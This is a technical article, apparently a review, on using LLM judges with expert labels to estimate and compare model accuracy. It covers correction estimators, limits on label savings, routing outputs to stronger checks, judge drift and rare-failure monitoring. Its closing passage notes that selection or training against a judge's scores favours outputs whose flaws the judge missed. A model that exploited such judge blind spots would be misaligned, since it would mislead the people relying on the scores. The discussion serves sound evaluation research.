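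A judge can be unbiased and still save no expert labels. If it accepts 90% of outputs at random, and the task model is also 90% accurate, its pass rate is exactly right and it agrees with the experts 82% of the time. But its verdicts don't correlate with the experts', so the factor is 1. Confirming that the bias is zero requires expert labels, and those labels alone would give the accuracy just as precisely.

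Rogan-Gladen needs a more accurate judge than PPI++ does. Lee and colleagues calculated how accurate the judge must be for the method to improve on the expert labels alone, assuming unlimited unlabelled outputs. If the judge's TPR and TNR are equal, both must be at least about 0.85, and that minimum is enough only when the task model's accuracy is 50%. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena met the requirement, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, an easier set of instructions.

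### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on how much a judge weaker than the task model can reduce the need for expert labels. If the judge's agreement with the experts is at least 0.5 and no higher than the task model's accuracy, then ρ² is at most 0.5, so the sample efficiency factor cannot exceed 2, however many outputs the judge scores.

A judge that meets this condition agrees with the experts no more often than one that accepts every output, but it can still be informative. In an extreme case, it can come close to the limit. Suppose a task model gets 990 of 1,000 outputs right, and the judge rejects all ten wrong outputs along with ten correct ones. The judge agrees with the experts on 99% of outputs, which equals the task model's accuracy. It has caught every error, but ρ² is only 0.495 and the factor is 1.98, because half of its rejections are mistakes.

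Dorner and colleagues also proved that PPI++ with the best λ has the lowest variance of any unbiased method that uses the judge's verdicts as given, without modeling how they depend on the task. Another method of this kind would therefore not get around the limit.

For yes-or-no questions where the judge's own answers serve as the key, agreement equals the judge's accuracy, so the limit applies whenever the judge is worse than the task model. If the task model also correctly answers every question the judge does, the factor is at most 1.125. The factor is only about 1.01 for each of the two models in the earlier example, where such a key reversed their ranking. The correction would restore the right order, but almost all the information would come from the experts.

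Whether the limit applies to open-ended work depends on the judge's measured agreement with the experts, not on which model is better at the task. A judge that could not write a good answer itself may still agree with them 95% of the time when grading a model that is 80% accurate, in which case the limit would not apply.

In tests that Dorner and colleagues ran in 2024, savings were usually well below the limit. On MMLU, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3-70B judged models ranging from Llama-2-7B to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best possible factor was above 2 only when strong judges scored the much weaker Llama-2-7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 judged six chat models, the best possible factor came close to 2 for some models but never reached it. Gains in other studies that Dorner and colleagues review were rarely equivalent to more than 50% extra labels.

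These models are now old. Newer judges make fewer errors, but so do newer task models. As a judge of coding agents, GPT-6 Sol had a median TPR of 77.8% and a median TNR of 60.0%. As a rough guide to newer models, the formula would give a factor of about 1.16 at those rates for an agent that resolves 70% of issues, which is close to the factor in the first example.

### When a judge can save more

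The limit is higher when judging is easier than doing the task. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge makes at least ε times as many errors as the task model, where ε is between 0 and 1, the factor is at most 2/ε. For example, if the task model is wrong on 10% of outputs and the judge disagrees with the experts on 5%, ε is 0.5 and the limit is 4. The judge in the table with a TPR of 0.99 and a TNR of 0.95 makes about a tenth as many errors as the task model. Its limit is nearly 19, but its actual factor is 8.25.

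Tasks with certificates or good reference answers are the most likely to qualify. A specialised judge may also qualify if there is plenty of data to train or tune it. The 12-call proof-checking ensemble described earlier reached a TPR and TNR of about 0.86 with gpt-oss-120B. For a task model that proves half of the problems, that would reduce the number of expert labels needed by a factor of about 2.1. But finding the ensemble's prompts took hundreds of graded proofs, and a fair count of the labels saved would subtract these.

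Judges that give a confidence score can save somewhat more expert labels than judges that only accept or reject. Dorner and colleagues used Llama-3.1-405B as the judge and scored each MMLU answer by the probability the judge gave it, which raised the savings factor for every model they tested. The factor stayed below 2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was stronger than the judge, and for two slightly weaker models. It rose just above 2 for Llama-3-70B, which was five points less accurate than the judge.

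Another option is to accept a little bias. The limit applies only to unbiased methods, and a slightly biased estimate can be closer to the truth on average if it varies less. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates accuracy, TPR and TNR together, but keeps the two rates within a range that the labels make plausible. This prevents the calculation from producing absurd rates when labels are scarce.

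Their method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, about the same improvement as adding 10% more labels. The gains were largest with few labels. If the method's limits on TPR and TNR are wrong, they cause a bias that more labels don't reduce. More labels do reduce the variance, so PPI++ and similar methods can become more accurate once there are enough labels.

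Shen and colleagues gained more, up to about 30%, by grouping outputs according to the judge's confidence and estimating each group separately (stratified sampling). This can help because the judge may be better than the task model within some groups even if it is worse overall, and because the grader can label more outputs in the groups where labels are most useful.

The first of these seems to be rare. Dorner and colleagues treated the 57 subjects in MMLU as groups. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, the factor was below 2 in every subject. Even when Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged GPT-4, a weaker model, the factor was above 2 in only six subjects. Most of the benefit of stratified sampling therefore probably comes from choosing how to divide the labels among the groups.

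### Which outputs the experts should label

Having experts review the outputs the judge is least sure about can give a worse estimate of accuracy than having them review a random sample, even though the uncertain outputs contain the most errors.

Suppose a judge gives 800 of 1,000 outputs a high score and 200 a low score, and that 95% of the high-scoring outputs and 50% of the low-scoring ones are correct. The true accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 86%. Experts label 200 of the outputs, 50 from the high-scoring group and 150 from the low-scoring group. About 122 of the 200 are correct, so the unweighted estimate of accuracy is 61%.

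To correct this, the grader has to estimate each group's accuracy separately and weight it by the group's size. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes the same point about audits that use a model's confidence to choose which outputs to check. The weighted estimate is right on average, but its precision depends on how the labels are divided:

| Labels in the high-scoring group | Labels in the low-scoring group | 95% margin, in points |
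|---|---|---|
| 50 | 150 | ±5.1 |
| Chosen at random from all outputs | – | ±4.8 |
| 160 | 40 | ±4.1 |
| 127 | 73 | ±3.8 |

The table treats the 1,000 outputs as a sample from a much larger set of the same kind. The best way to divide the expert labels is in proportion to each group's size times the standard deviation of its labels. The low-scoring group then gets more labels than its size alone would justify, but most still go to the high-scoring group, because a small error in its estimated accuracy affects 80% of the outputs.

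The estimate in the last row is as precise as one from 1.6 times as many randomly chosen labels. PPI++ with random labels and the same two scores could reach a factor of at most 1.37. The factor-of-two limit assumes random labelling, so choosing carefully which items to label can improve on it, by an amount that depends on how unevenly the errors are spread. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) identifies three things that determine the benefit: this unevenness, how often the cheap rater is wrong, and how much the expensive rater's verdicts vary.

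The same methods work when a small model scores everything and a large model, rather than a person, scores a sample. The result then estimates how the large model would have scored all the outputs, so it includes the large model's errors.

### Sending doubtful outputs to a stronger check

Sometimes a grader needs a reliable verdict on each output, not only an overall score for the set. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) study how to divide the work between a cheap judge that gives scores from 0 to 1 and a costly check that settles whether an output is correct. They show that the best policy is to accept outputs that score above an upper threshold, reject those that score below a lower one, and send the rest to the costly check.

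The thresholds depend on what the mistakes cost. Suppose a strong check costs $1, accepting a wrong output costs $10 and rejecting a correct one costs $5. If an output has a probability w of being correct, accepting it costs $10 × (1 − w) on average and rejecting it costs $5 × w. Accepting is cheapest when w is above 0.9, rejecting is cheapest when w is below 0.2, and the strong check is cheapest in between.

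This calculation uses the judge's score as the probability w, so the scores have to be calibrated, meaning that 95% of outputs scoring 0.95 should be correct, for example. If only 70% of them are, accepting such an output costs $3 on average instead of 50 cents, and the grader should have paid for the check. Judges' raw scores are often not calibrated, but a grader can use labelled outputs to find what share is correct at each score and replace the score with that share.

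Calibration alone isn't enough. The judge described earlier that gives every answer 0.85 is perfectly calibrated for a task model that is right 85% of the time, but with the costs above it would send every output to the stronger check. Kiyani and colleagues call the missing property sharpness, meaning how often scores are close to 0 or 1.

They also give an algorithm that controls errors without assuming calibrated scores. The grader sets the maximum share of wrong outputs that may be accepted and of correct outputs that may be rejected, and the algorithm adjusts the thresholds as results come in. When the strong check finds a wrong output, the upper threshold rises if the output scored above it and falls slightly if the output scored below it. These changes balance out when the share of wrong outputs scoring above the threshold equals the maximum the grader set.

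For this to work, the strong check must also cover a small random share of the outputs with very high or very low scores. Otherwise, wrong outputs that the judge confidently accepts would go unnoticed, and the threshold would never adjust for them. If each of these outputs has a 5% chance of being checked, each one checked counts 20 times as much in the update, because it also stands for 19 unchecked outputs.

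Kiyani and colleagues tested the algorithm on small Sudoku puzzles that a model filled in one digit at a time. With the strong check on every step, the model solved 44.2% of the puzzles and used 5.32 strong checks per puzzle. With the algorithm, it solved 43.1% and used 2.87, which is 46% fewer. With the weak judge alone, it solved 33.6%.

The algorithm saved fewer checks on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition math problems. Sending everything to the strong check gave 63.5% accuracy with 2.8 checks per problem, while the algorithm gave 60% with 2 checks. The judge's scores were less decisive on these problems, so each skipped check reduced accuracy more. Open-ended work by a strong task model is probably closer to this case than to Sudoku.

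### How selective checking can bias a comparison

Comparing models by the final verdicts from such a system can make one look better than another when it isn't, because the strong check corrects errors only where the judge had low confidence.

Suppose two task models each get 800 of 1,000 outputs right, and the system never rejects a correct one. The judge has low confidence in 150 of the first model's 200 wrong outputs and sends them to the strong check, which rejects them. It confidently accepts the other 50, so the first model scores 85%. The second model's mistakes are more plausible, so the judge sends only 60 of them to the strong check and accepts 140, and the second model scores 94%. The second model appears nine points better because its errors are harder to notice.

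Dorner and colleagues warn that letting a judge skip outputs it is unsure about can still bias a comparison between two models. This can happen if the judge skips more of one model's outputs than the other's, or if the mix of right and wrong outputs it skips differs between the models. The two scores then cover different selections of tasks.

The random checks can correct for this. If the grader checks 5% of the confidently accepted outputs from each model, they should find about 7 of the second model's 140 hidden errors and 2 or 3 of the first model's 50. The grader can then multiply each count by 20 and subtract the result from the number accepted to get an unbiased estimate of how many of that model's accepted outputs are correct. These estimates are rough because they are based on so few errors, so a grader who mainly wants to compare the models should check a larger share.

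Comparing two models also takes more labels than measuring one. If each score has a margin of error of 2 points and the two samples are independent, the margin for the difference is about 2.8 points. Labelling both models' outputs on the same tasks usually reduces this margin, because tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. Dorner and colleagues show that choosing the two values of λ together can reduce it further. With three or more models, however, this gives each pair its own values, so the results can be circular, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A.

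## How stable a judge's error rates must be

To correct a judge's scores on one set of outputs, a grader uses the TPR and TNR measured against expert labels on another set. These rates can differ between task models, because judges tend to miss more of the mistakes that stronger models make. So a grader who reuses the rates for a different model has to know how much they can vary before a comparison becomes unreliable.

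Suppose someone wants to claim that one model is more accurate than another. Five conditions, checked in this order, would justify trusting the claim:

1. Youden's J is clearly above zero for both models.
2. The judge has nearly the same TPR and TNR on both models, or the grader has measured the rates for each model separately.
3. The bias that may remain in each corrected score is less than half the difference the grader wants to detect.
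4. The confidence interval for the difference excludes a tie.
5. The result is the same with another prompt, with another judge and in each band of task difficulty.

The order of the checks matters because a comparison can pass the last two and still be wrong if it fails an earlier one. An interval can rule out a tie but put the wrong side ahead, and a second judge can repeat the first judge's mistake.

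J comes first because a judge with a J of zero reports the same pass rate whatever the model's accuracy, and a judge with a negative J tends to rank models backwards. When the judge's error rates are the same for both models, the reported difference in pass rate is J times the real difference in accuracy, so any positive J keeps the models in the right order.

A small labelled set can show that J is positive without measuring it precisely. If a judge has a TPR of 0.90 and a TNR of 0.60 on 200 labelled outputs from a model that is 85% accurate, its J is 0.50, give or take 0.18. Dividing a reported lead of 3 points by J then gives a real lead that could be anywhere from 4.4 to 9.4 points, before counting the uncertainty in the 3 points.

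### How far the rates may differ between two models

Labelling one model's outputs and using the resulting rates for both models halves the experts' work. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, worked out what this shortcut costs when the rates differ. If a grader corrects model A's score with rates from model B, the error in A's corrected accuracy is

error = [A's accuracy × gap in TPR − (1 − A's accuracy) × gap in TNR] / J

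Each gap is the judge's rate on model A minus its rate on model B, and J is the judge's value on B. B's score is correct apart from sampling error, so the whole error in A's score carries over to the comparison between the two models.

This formula gives a limit on how unstable the rates may be. Suppose model A is 70% accurate, the grader wants to detect a difference of 5 points, and only one of the two rates differs between the models. To keep the error below 2.5 points, the gap has to stay below these values:

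| J | Largest gap in TNR, in points | Largest gap in TPR, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6.7 | 2.9 |
| 0.55 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| 0.20 | 1.7 | 0.7 |

Many judges' error rates differ by far more than five points from one model to another. *Variation in Verification* reports a judge with a true negative rate (TNR) of 0.68 on one model's solutions and 0.17 on another's. A judge's rates on two versions of the same model will usually be closer, but a grader who hasn't measured them has no good reason to assume they are within five points of each other.

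Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, along with the difference between the two values. A difference in J is a useful warning sign, but two models can have the same J and very different error rates. Suppose two models are both 70% accurate, and the judge has a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.60 on the first, and a TPR of 0.85 and a TNR of 0.70 on the second. J is 0.55 for both, but the judge passes 78.5% of the first model's outputs and 68.5% of the second's. Applying a shared correction increases this false lead from 10 points to 18. Comparing TPR and TNR separately is safer.

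A single accuracy figure for the judge can also hide such gaps. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) studied a scorer used to compare six ways of prompting the same task models. The scorer checked answers about invented films, cities and scientists for unsupported claims. In a balanced sample of 288 responses, its overall F1 was 0.916, but the share of acceptable responses it wrongly flagged ranged from 2.6% with one prompt to 33.3% with another.

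On 300 matched pairs of responses, one prompt raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points according to the scorer, but by only 2.3 points according to the reference labels, and the interval for the smaller estimate included zero. The reference labels came from another language model, so the study doesn't show how far either figure was from the truth. With only 48 responses per prompt, chance could also explain the range of false alarms.

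### How a small error in TNR grows

Measuring the rates separately for each model avoids the shared correction, but the measurements are never exact. If a grader's figure for TNR is too high by δ, the Rogan-Gladen correction assumes that the judge accepted fewer wrong outputs than it really did and counts the extra ones as correct. The corrected accuracy is then too high by

δ × (1 − accuracy) / (J + δ)

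For a model that is 70% accurate, an error of 5 points in TNR has these effects:

| True J | TNR 5 points too high | TNR 5 points too low |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | +2.5 points | −3.0 points |
| 0.20 | +6.0 points | −10.0 points |

Neither judge can safely rank two models that are 5 points apart. Suppose the models' true accuracies are 70% and 75%, and the judge's actual J is 0.55 for both. If the TNR used in the correction is 5 points above the judge's actual TNR for the weaker model and 5 points below it for the stronger one, both models get a corrected score of 72.5%. With a J of 0.20, the weaker model gets 76.0% and the stronger one 66.7%. The bias in each score has to stay below half the difference between the models because two biases in opposite directions add up.

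An error in TPR does more damage when the task model is accurate, because the formula multiplies it by the accuracy instead of by the share of wrong outputs. If J is 0.55, overestimating TPR by 5 points lowers the corrected score of a 70% accurate model by 5.8 points. But correct outputs are easier to find, so graders can usually measure TPR more precisely.

PPI++ avoids this source of bias if the experts label a random sample of each model's outputs, since it doesn't divide by J. A grader can't use PPI++ to save labels by reusing another model's labeled sample, though. Fiedler shows that only λ = 1/J would remove the bias in that case, which turns PPI++ into the Rogan-Gladen estimator.

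### A shared correction that reversed the result

Fiedler first tested these methods in simulations of two models whose true accuracies were 5 points apart. For each model, the judge's TPR and TNR were equal. In one series, J was 0.05 higher for the second model, and Fiedler varied the overall level of J. The raw difference was biased at every level, though only slightly when J was high. The intervals from the shared correction missed the true difference too often even at moderate values of J, and the bias grew as J fell. The intervals from PPI++ with separate labels for each model contained the true difference close to the intended 95% of the time.

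In the other series, J was 0.3 for the first model, and Fiedler raised it for the second. By the time the gap in J reached 0.3, the shared correction had a larger bias and worse coverage than the uncorrected scores. These simulations are a fairly mild test of the shared correction, because when a judge is better at both accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones, the two resulting errors partly cancel.

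Fiedler then used real answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to 717 biology questions from MMLU-Pro. The judge, Mistral Large, saw each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether that reasoning led to the correct option. Its J was 0.094 for Gemma 3, with an interval that included zero, and 0.382 for Qwen 2.5. A third of the questions supplied the labels, and the other two thirds served as the test set.

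| Method | Labels | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Difference in points, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | – | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 |
| Raw pass rate | 0 | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's rates for both | 239 | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate rates | 478 | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | About 239 | 80.7% | 65.8% | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |
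| PPI++, separate labels | 478 | 80.6% | 66.5% | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) |

The raw scores wrongly put Qwen ahead of Gemma because the judge accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers and only 74.6% of Gemma's. The shared correction divided this false gap of 12.7 points by Qwen's J of 0.382, which enlarged it to 33 points. The interval around the corrected gap was far from zero, so a reader would have had no reason to doubt that Qwen was better.

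PPI++ got the direction of the difference right, but its intervals also missed the true value. The likely cause is an unlucky draw of labelled questions. Gemma 3 seems to have done better on the labelled third than on the rest, and PPI++ relies almost entirely on the labels when J is as low as it was for Gemma 3.

Some of the judge's errors may also have arisen because it had to decide whether the reasoning was sound, while the answer key covers only the final choice. If Gemma 3 often chose the right option through weak reasoning, some of the judge's rejections of correct answers were reasonable, but the resulting score was still a poor measure of accuracy.

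In mathematics, the warning signs were much weaker. The models were only 0.3 points apart, and Mistral Large had a J of 0.397 for one and 0.516 for the other. The interval for this difference in J included zero, so an ordinary significance test would not have ruled out using the same correction for both models. But that correction put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points, with an interval from 3.0 to 15.6. Failing to find a difference between two sets of error rates therefore doesn't show that they are close enough to use the same correction.

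A comparison can also be right by luck. On law questions, the judge passed 72.3% of one model's answers and 69.8% of the other's, while the models' true accuracies were 33.4% and 30.8%. Both pass rates were about 39 points too high, so the 2.5-point difference between them was close to the true difference of 2.6 points. J was below 0.2 for both models, so there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel this closely for another pair.

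### What it costs to know TNR

Measuring a TNR of around 0.60 to within 5 points either way, with 95% confidence, takes 1.96² × 0.60 × 0.40/0.05², or about 369, wrong outputs. The more accurate the task model, the more outputs the experts have to label to find that many:

| Task model's accuracy | Outputs to label | Margin for accuracy from these labels alone |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1,230 | ±2.6 points |
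| 85% | 2,460 | ±1.4 points |
| 95% | 7,380 | ±0.5 points |
| 99% | 36,900 | ±0.1 points |

A grader with enough labels to know the TNR this well can use them to measure the model's accuracy more precisely than the corrected judge could. For a model that is 85% accurate, 2,460 labels give its accuracy to within 1.4 points. If the grader only wants to know whether this model beats one that is 80% accurate, about 900 labels for each model give an 80% chance of detecting the difference without a judge.

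Showing that a judge's error rates differ between two models also takes many labels. Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point difference between error rates of around 20% and 30% takes about 292 relevant outputs per group. If the error rate is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, only wrong answers are relevant, so models that are 85% accurate need about 1,950 labels each.

A precise TNR can still be useful if the grader will use the judge's verdicts on individual outputs, for example to filter answers. Measuring it also takes much less work when a program can find the wrong outputs. But for scoring a model once, a modest random sample and PPI++ make better use of the experts' time. The grader can report the rough TPR and TNR from the same sample as a warning, without basing the score on them.

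### Choosing which outputs to label

Experts can label a random or weighted sample to measure the judge's error rates, and a second sample to look for the judge's weaknesses, for example on long answers, difficult tasks or cases where two judges disagree. Error rates from the second sample don't apply to ordinary outputs. With one of Crayton's prompts, 66.7% of the scorer's flags were correct in a sample chosen for difficulty, compared with 95.8% in the balanced sample.

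If experts label both models' answers to the same tasks, the grader can calculate the difference between the models' expert scores and compare it with the difference the judge found. When Crayton tried to correct one comparison using the judge's error rates from 48 responses per prompt, the estimated effect was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. Direct labels on 300 matched pairs gave 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8. The direct comparison used more labels, but it also avoided assuming that error rates from one sample held in another.

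Random samples, especially small ones, can be unrepresentative. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to choose a better sample for estimating how closely a judge's scores track those of human raters. Several other models first score all the outputs. The method then draws 20 random samples and picks the one in which the judge's correlation with those models is closest to its correlation across the full set. Experts label only that sample.

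Compared with a single random sample, this method reduced the average error of the estimate by 18.7% and could reach the same precision with 32.5% fewer labels. It was also somewhat better at determining whether a judge met a required level of reliability. But it is designed for correlations and similar measures, not TNR, and its estimates are not guaranteed to be unbiased. If the other models miss the same problems as the judge, a sample can appear typical based on all of their results and still be unrepresentative of the judge's errors.

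### Checking that the result holds

The confidence interval should be for the difference itself and include the uncertainty from both the labels and the judge's verdicts. Fiedler does this by repeatedly resampling the tasks, keeping both models' answers to each task together, and recalculating the corrected difference each time.

The interval covers only random error, so the grader should widen it by any bias that may remain. Suppose the corrected lead is 6 points, with an interval from 3 to 9, and each model's score could still be biased by up to 2 points in either direction. Together, the two biases could shift the lead by up to 4 points. The widened interval runs from −1 to 13, so a tie is still possible.

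The easiest further check is to change the prompt. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) reports that Mistral Small 3.2, used as a judge, gave 93% of 300 machine learning research proposals the same score. It still listed different defects for different proposals, so its output did depend on their content. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning raised the standard deviation of its scores from 0.31 to 0.53, while the same change had no effect on the previous version of the model. A ranking that depends on such wording is weak evidence about the task models.

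A second judge can expose a problem, but its agreement with the first is only weak evidence that a result is right. When Gemma 4 31B also judged the answers in Fiedler's biology test, the shared correction again put the wrong model ahead, this time by 21.8 points. Both judges rejected about a quarter of Gemma 3's correct answers and almost none of Qwen's.

Breaking the results down by difficulty and type of error can show why two models get different error rates. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted four types of error in answers and had seven judges choose between the flawed and the sound version. On a set of difficult pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate judge overall, at 89.7%, but it chose correctly only 59.2% of the time when the flaw was a missing qualification. Claude Haiku 4.5, at 80.5% overall, did 11.3 points better on those cases.

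The researchers picked these pairs because at least one judge got them wrong, so the percentages are lower than they would be on ordinary answers. The pattern is still a problem for comparisons. If one task model tends to invent facts and another tends to leave out caveats, a judge like Sonnet 4.5 will catch more of the first model's errors, even if both models are wrong equally often.

The grader shouldn't expect a statistically clear result in every difficulty band, because with three bands of equal size, each confidence interval is about 1.7 times as wide as the one for all the tasks. It's enough that the same model leads in every band. If the lead comes entirely from the hardest tasks, where judges are least reliable, experts should label more of those tasks before anyone relies on the lead.

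### Re-testing after a change

MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for teachers and students, uses judge models to monitor its products. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a vendor upgraded one of these judges, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in one day. The team had to investigate before it could confirm that the judge had changed and the product hadn't.

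The direction of such changes is hard to predict. In a study of essay scoring, Sunkavalli tested five updates to judge models and could not show that any new version was equivalent to the old one. Agreement with human markers rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell by a larger amount from 4.5 to 4.6. The models ran on a hosted service, so changes in the service may explain part of these differences.

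Zhang and Yang avoided that problem by using fixed copies of open models. They replaced each of three judges with the next version from the same family. If a research team had selected the top 30% of proposals by score, replacing the judge would have changed between 37% and 59% of the selection. Much of that change was random, since running the same version twice also changes the selection. The new versions added 12, 35 and 14 percentage points to the change that repetition alone would have caused.

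A grader also can't always correct the scores by adding or subtracting a constant. Gemma 4 was harsher than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. Zhang and Yang therefore suggest running a new judge on a small fixed set of proposals, using about 200 calls, before it replaces the old one. If more than half its scores are identical, or it barely separates sound proposals from flawed ones, the team shouldn't use it. If it changes the order of the proposals more than repeated runs of the same judge would, the team should either rescore everything or keep the old judge. If only the average has moved, adjusting the scale may be enough.

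The suggested cut-offs are tentative because Zhang and Yang set them after seeing some of the data. The small test set can also understate a change. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, the two versions disagreed on whether a proposal passed for 12.5% of the proposals in the test set but 33% of those in the larger pool.

If the judge, its version or its prompt changes, the grader can measure the new error rates without new labels by running the new judge on outputs that experts have already labelled. If the task model changes, the grader needs a new labelled sample, because nobody knows how well the judge catches the new model's mistakes. The same applies after a large change to the tasks.

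For continuous monitoring, *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes mixing a fixed set of human-labelled outputs into the stream that the judge scores. Changes to the product can't affect these outputs, so if their scores move, the judge must have changed. When the judge was switched from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method identified the judge as the cause in all 60 test runs. It can't detect that the judge has become worse at catching a new task model's errors, since the fixed set contains none of that model's outputs.

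How often the grader tests for a change also affects the risk of a false alarm. A common approach is to run a significance test after every new observation and raise an alarm whenever the p-value falls below 0.05. In the same experiments, this produced a false alarm in 75% of streams in which nothing had changed, because each test added another chance of error. A grader should either test at a few times chosen in advance or use a method designed for continuous testing.

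### When failures are rare

If nearly all outputs are acceptable, a judge can have excellent error rates and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of 100,000 outputs are bad, and a judge catches all of them but wrongly rejects 1% of the good ones. It raises 1,099 alarms, of which 999 are false. In general,

share of alarms that are real = TNR × w / [TNR × w + (1 − TPR) × (1 − w)]

where w is the share of outputs that are wrong. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) gives a medical example. If 5% of cases contained an unsafe action, 63% of the strongest judge's warnings would be real, but if only 1% did, the figure would be 25%.

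Here, the stability of TPR matters most. If the judge's TPR fell from 99.0% to 98.9%, it would raise about 100 extra false alarms, as many as there are real failures. The failure rate would then appear to have doubled on a dashboard that subtracted the expected 999 false alarms. Measuring a TPR of 99% to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 38,000 labelled correct outputs, which means few teams could detect such a change.

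Rohlfs and colleagues had this problem with MagicSchool's judges. A second model re-examined 140,000 failures reported over six months and didn't confirm 94% of them. The second model could also be wrong, but when the team used fixed rules and human review to check the judges' 4,002 flags on 2,482 synthetic test cases, only 24 were real.

The team made three changes to its 21 evaluators, each of which looks for one type of failure. It chose a judge model for each evaluator, rewrote the rubrics so that only clear and serious failures counted, and often ran the judge three to five times, reporting a failure only if every run found one. On the same cases, the evaluators then raised 88 flags, of which 43 were real (48.9%, up from 0.6% before the changes).

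Requiring several rejections before failing an output lets more bad outputs pass. If a judge with a TPR of 0.90 and a TNR of 0.60 made independent errors, requiring three rejections out of three would raise TPR to 0.999 but cut TNR to 0.22. To guard against this, the team wrote 570 examples of severe failures, and the new evaluators caught all of them. But some evaluators had only 12 examples, and catching 12 out of 12 is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 73.5%.

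The severe examples were deliberately obvious, so they don't show how many milder failures the evaluators now miss. The team also tuned the evaluators on the same 2,482 cases it used to report the improvement, and it checked the later flags, but not the earlier ones, entirely by hand. The reduction in false alarms is too large for these problems to explain, but nobody has measured the TNR for ordinary failures. That gap is acceptable for deciding which reports an analyst should read first, but Rohlfs and colleagues say the same rule would be unsuitable for moderating live conversations.

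## Selecting or training a model on a weak judge's scores

Correcting a judge's average score with expert labels doesn't help when the judge's scores determine which answer a user sees or which behaviour training rewards. An output can score highly because it is good or because the judge missed its flaws, and selecting for high scores favours both kinds. As the selection or training pushes harder for high scores, more of the resulting outputs are ones the judge overrated.

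### Picking the best of N answers

In best-of-N selection, the task model writes N answers to the same prompt and the judge picks the one it scores highest. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, calculated the gain when the judge's score P and the true quality G are jointly normal with correlation ρ. If both are measured in standard deviations from their averages, then

G = ρ × P + √(1 − ρ²) × Z

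where Z is noise unrelated to the judge's score. The judge picks the highest P without seeing Z, so Z averages zero in the chosen answer, and

expected gain = ρ × (average of the largest of N standard normal values)

For N = 16, the largest value averages 1.77, so a perfect judge gains 1.77 standard deviations over a random pick, while a judge with ρ = 0.5 gains 0.88. The judge with ρ = 0.5 needs about 31 candidates to match a perfect judge choosing from 4, and roughly 2,800 to match one choosing from 16.

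The relevant correlation is the one measured among answers to the same prompt. Landesberg found it to be 0.27 for chat responses, so the formula predicts 27% of the perfect judge's gain. Selection captured 21%, which is close to that prediction. Ties are one reason a judge can fall short. If four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and the judge gives them all the same score, its pick is random and has an average quality of 0.74.

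Even random errors in a judge's verdicts greatly reduce the accuracy of the answers it selects. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested how well a judge could select from a small model's 32 attempts at each school mathematics problem. The model was right on 20.9% of single attempts, and selection by a perfect judge raised accuracy to 77.2%. Flipping 10% of the verdicts at random cut this to 53.1%, and flipping 30% cut it to 28.7%. Taking the most common answer, without a judge, gave 45.5%. A test with enough prompts can rank models despite such errors, but adding prompts doesn't help the judge choose between answers to any one of them.

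Hard prompts are the most dangerous because correct answers to them are rare, so most accepted answers can be wrong, as in the factoring experiment. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports that when human experts rechecked accepted answers, they found a larger share wrong where the task model had needed more attempts. Judge models underestimated this problem.

Reddy M and Karmakar also tested real judges on programming problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the programs, and Haiku 4.5 and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them without running them. On one benchmark, the quality of Haiku's pick was 84% of the best available with 2 candidates but only 73% with 32. Sonnet's figure fell from 86% to 82%, which could be due to chance. These ratios can fall even when the picks improve, because the best of 32 programs is usually better than the best of 2. Haiku's drop therefore shows that it missed much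 of the improvement available from the extra candidates, but doesn't show that its picks got worse.

More candidates can make the picks worse, though. In a simpler experiment with tiny programs, a crude learned scorer chose better programs as N rose to about 512, and worse ones beyond that. At 2,048 candidates, its picks matched 10% of the expected outputs on average, compared with 83% for a perfect judge. In a larger version of the experiment, quality levelled off instead of falling. Under the normal model, the expected gain always rises with N, so the model predicts neither result.

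### Why training breaks the assumption

The formula assumes that score and quality are related in the same way at every score, including the highest. Training makes this assumption much less likely to hold, because it changes what the task model writes. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers, the judge scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. After hundreds of updates, the judge may be scoring kinds of answers that were very rare in the sample used to measure its correlation with the experts.

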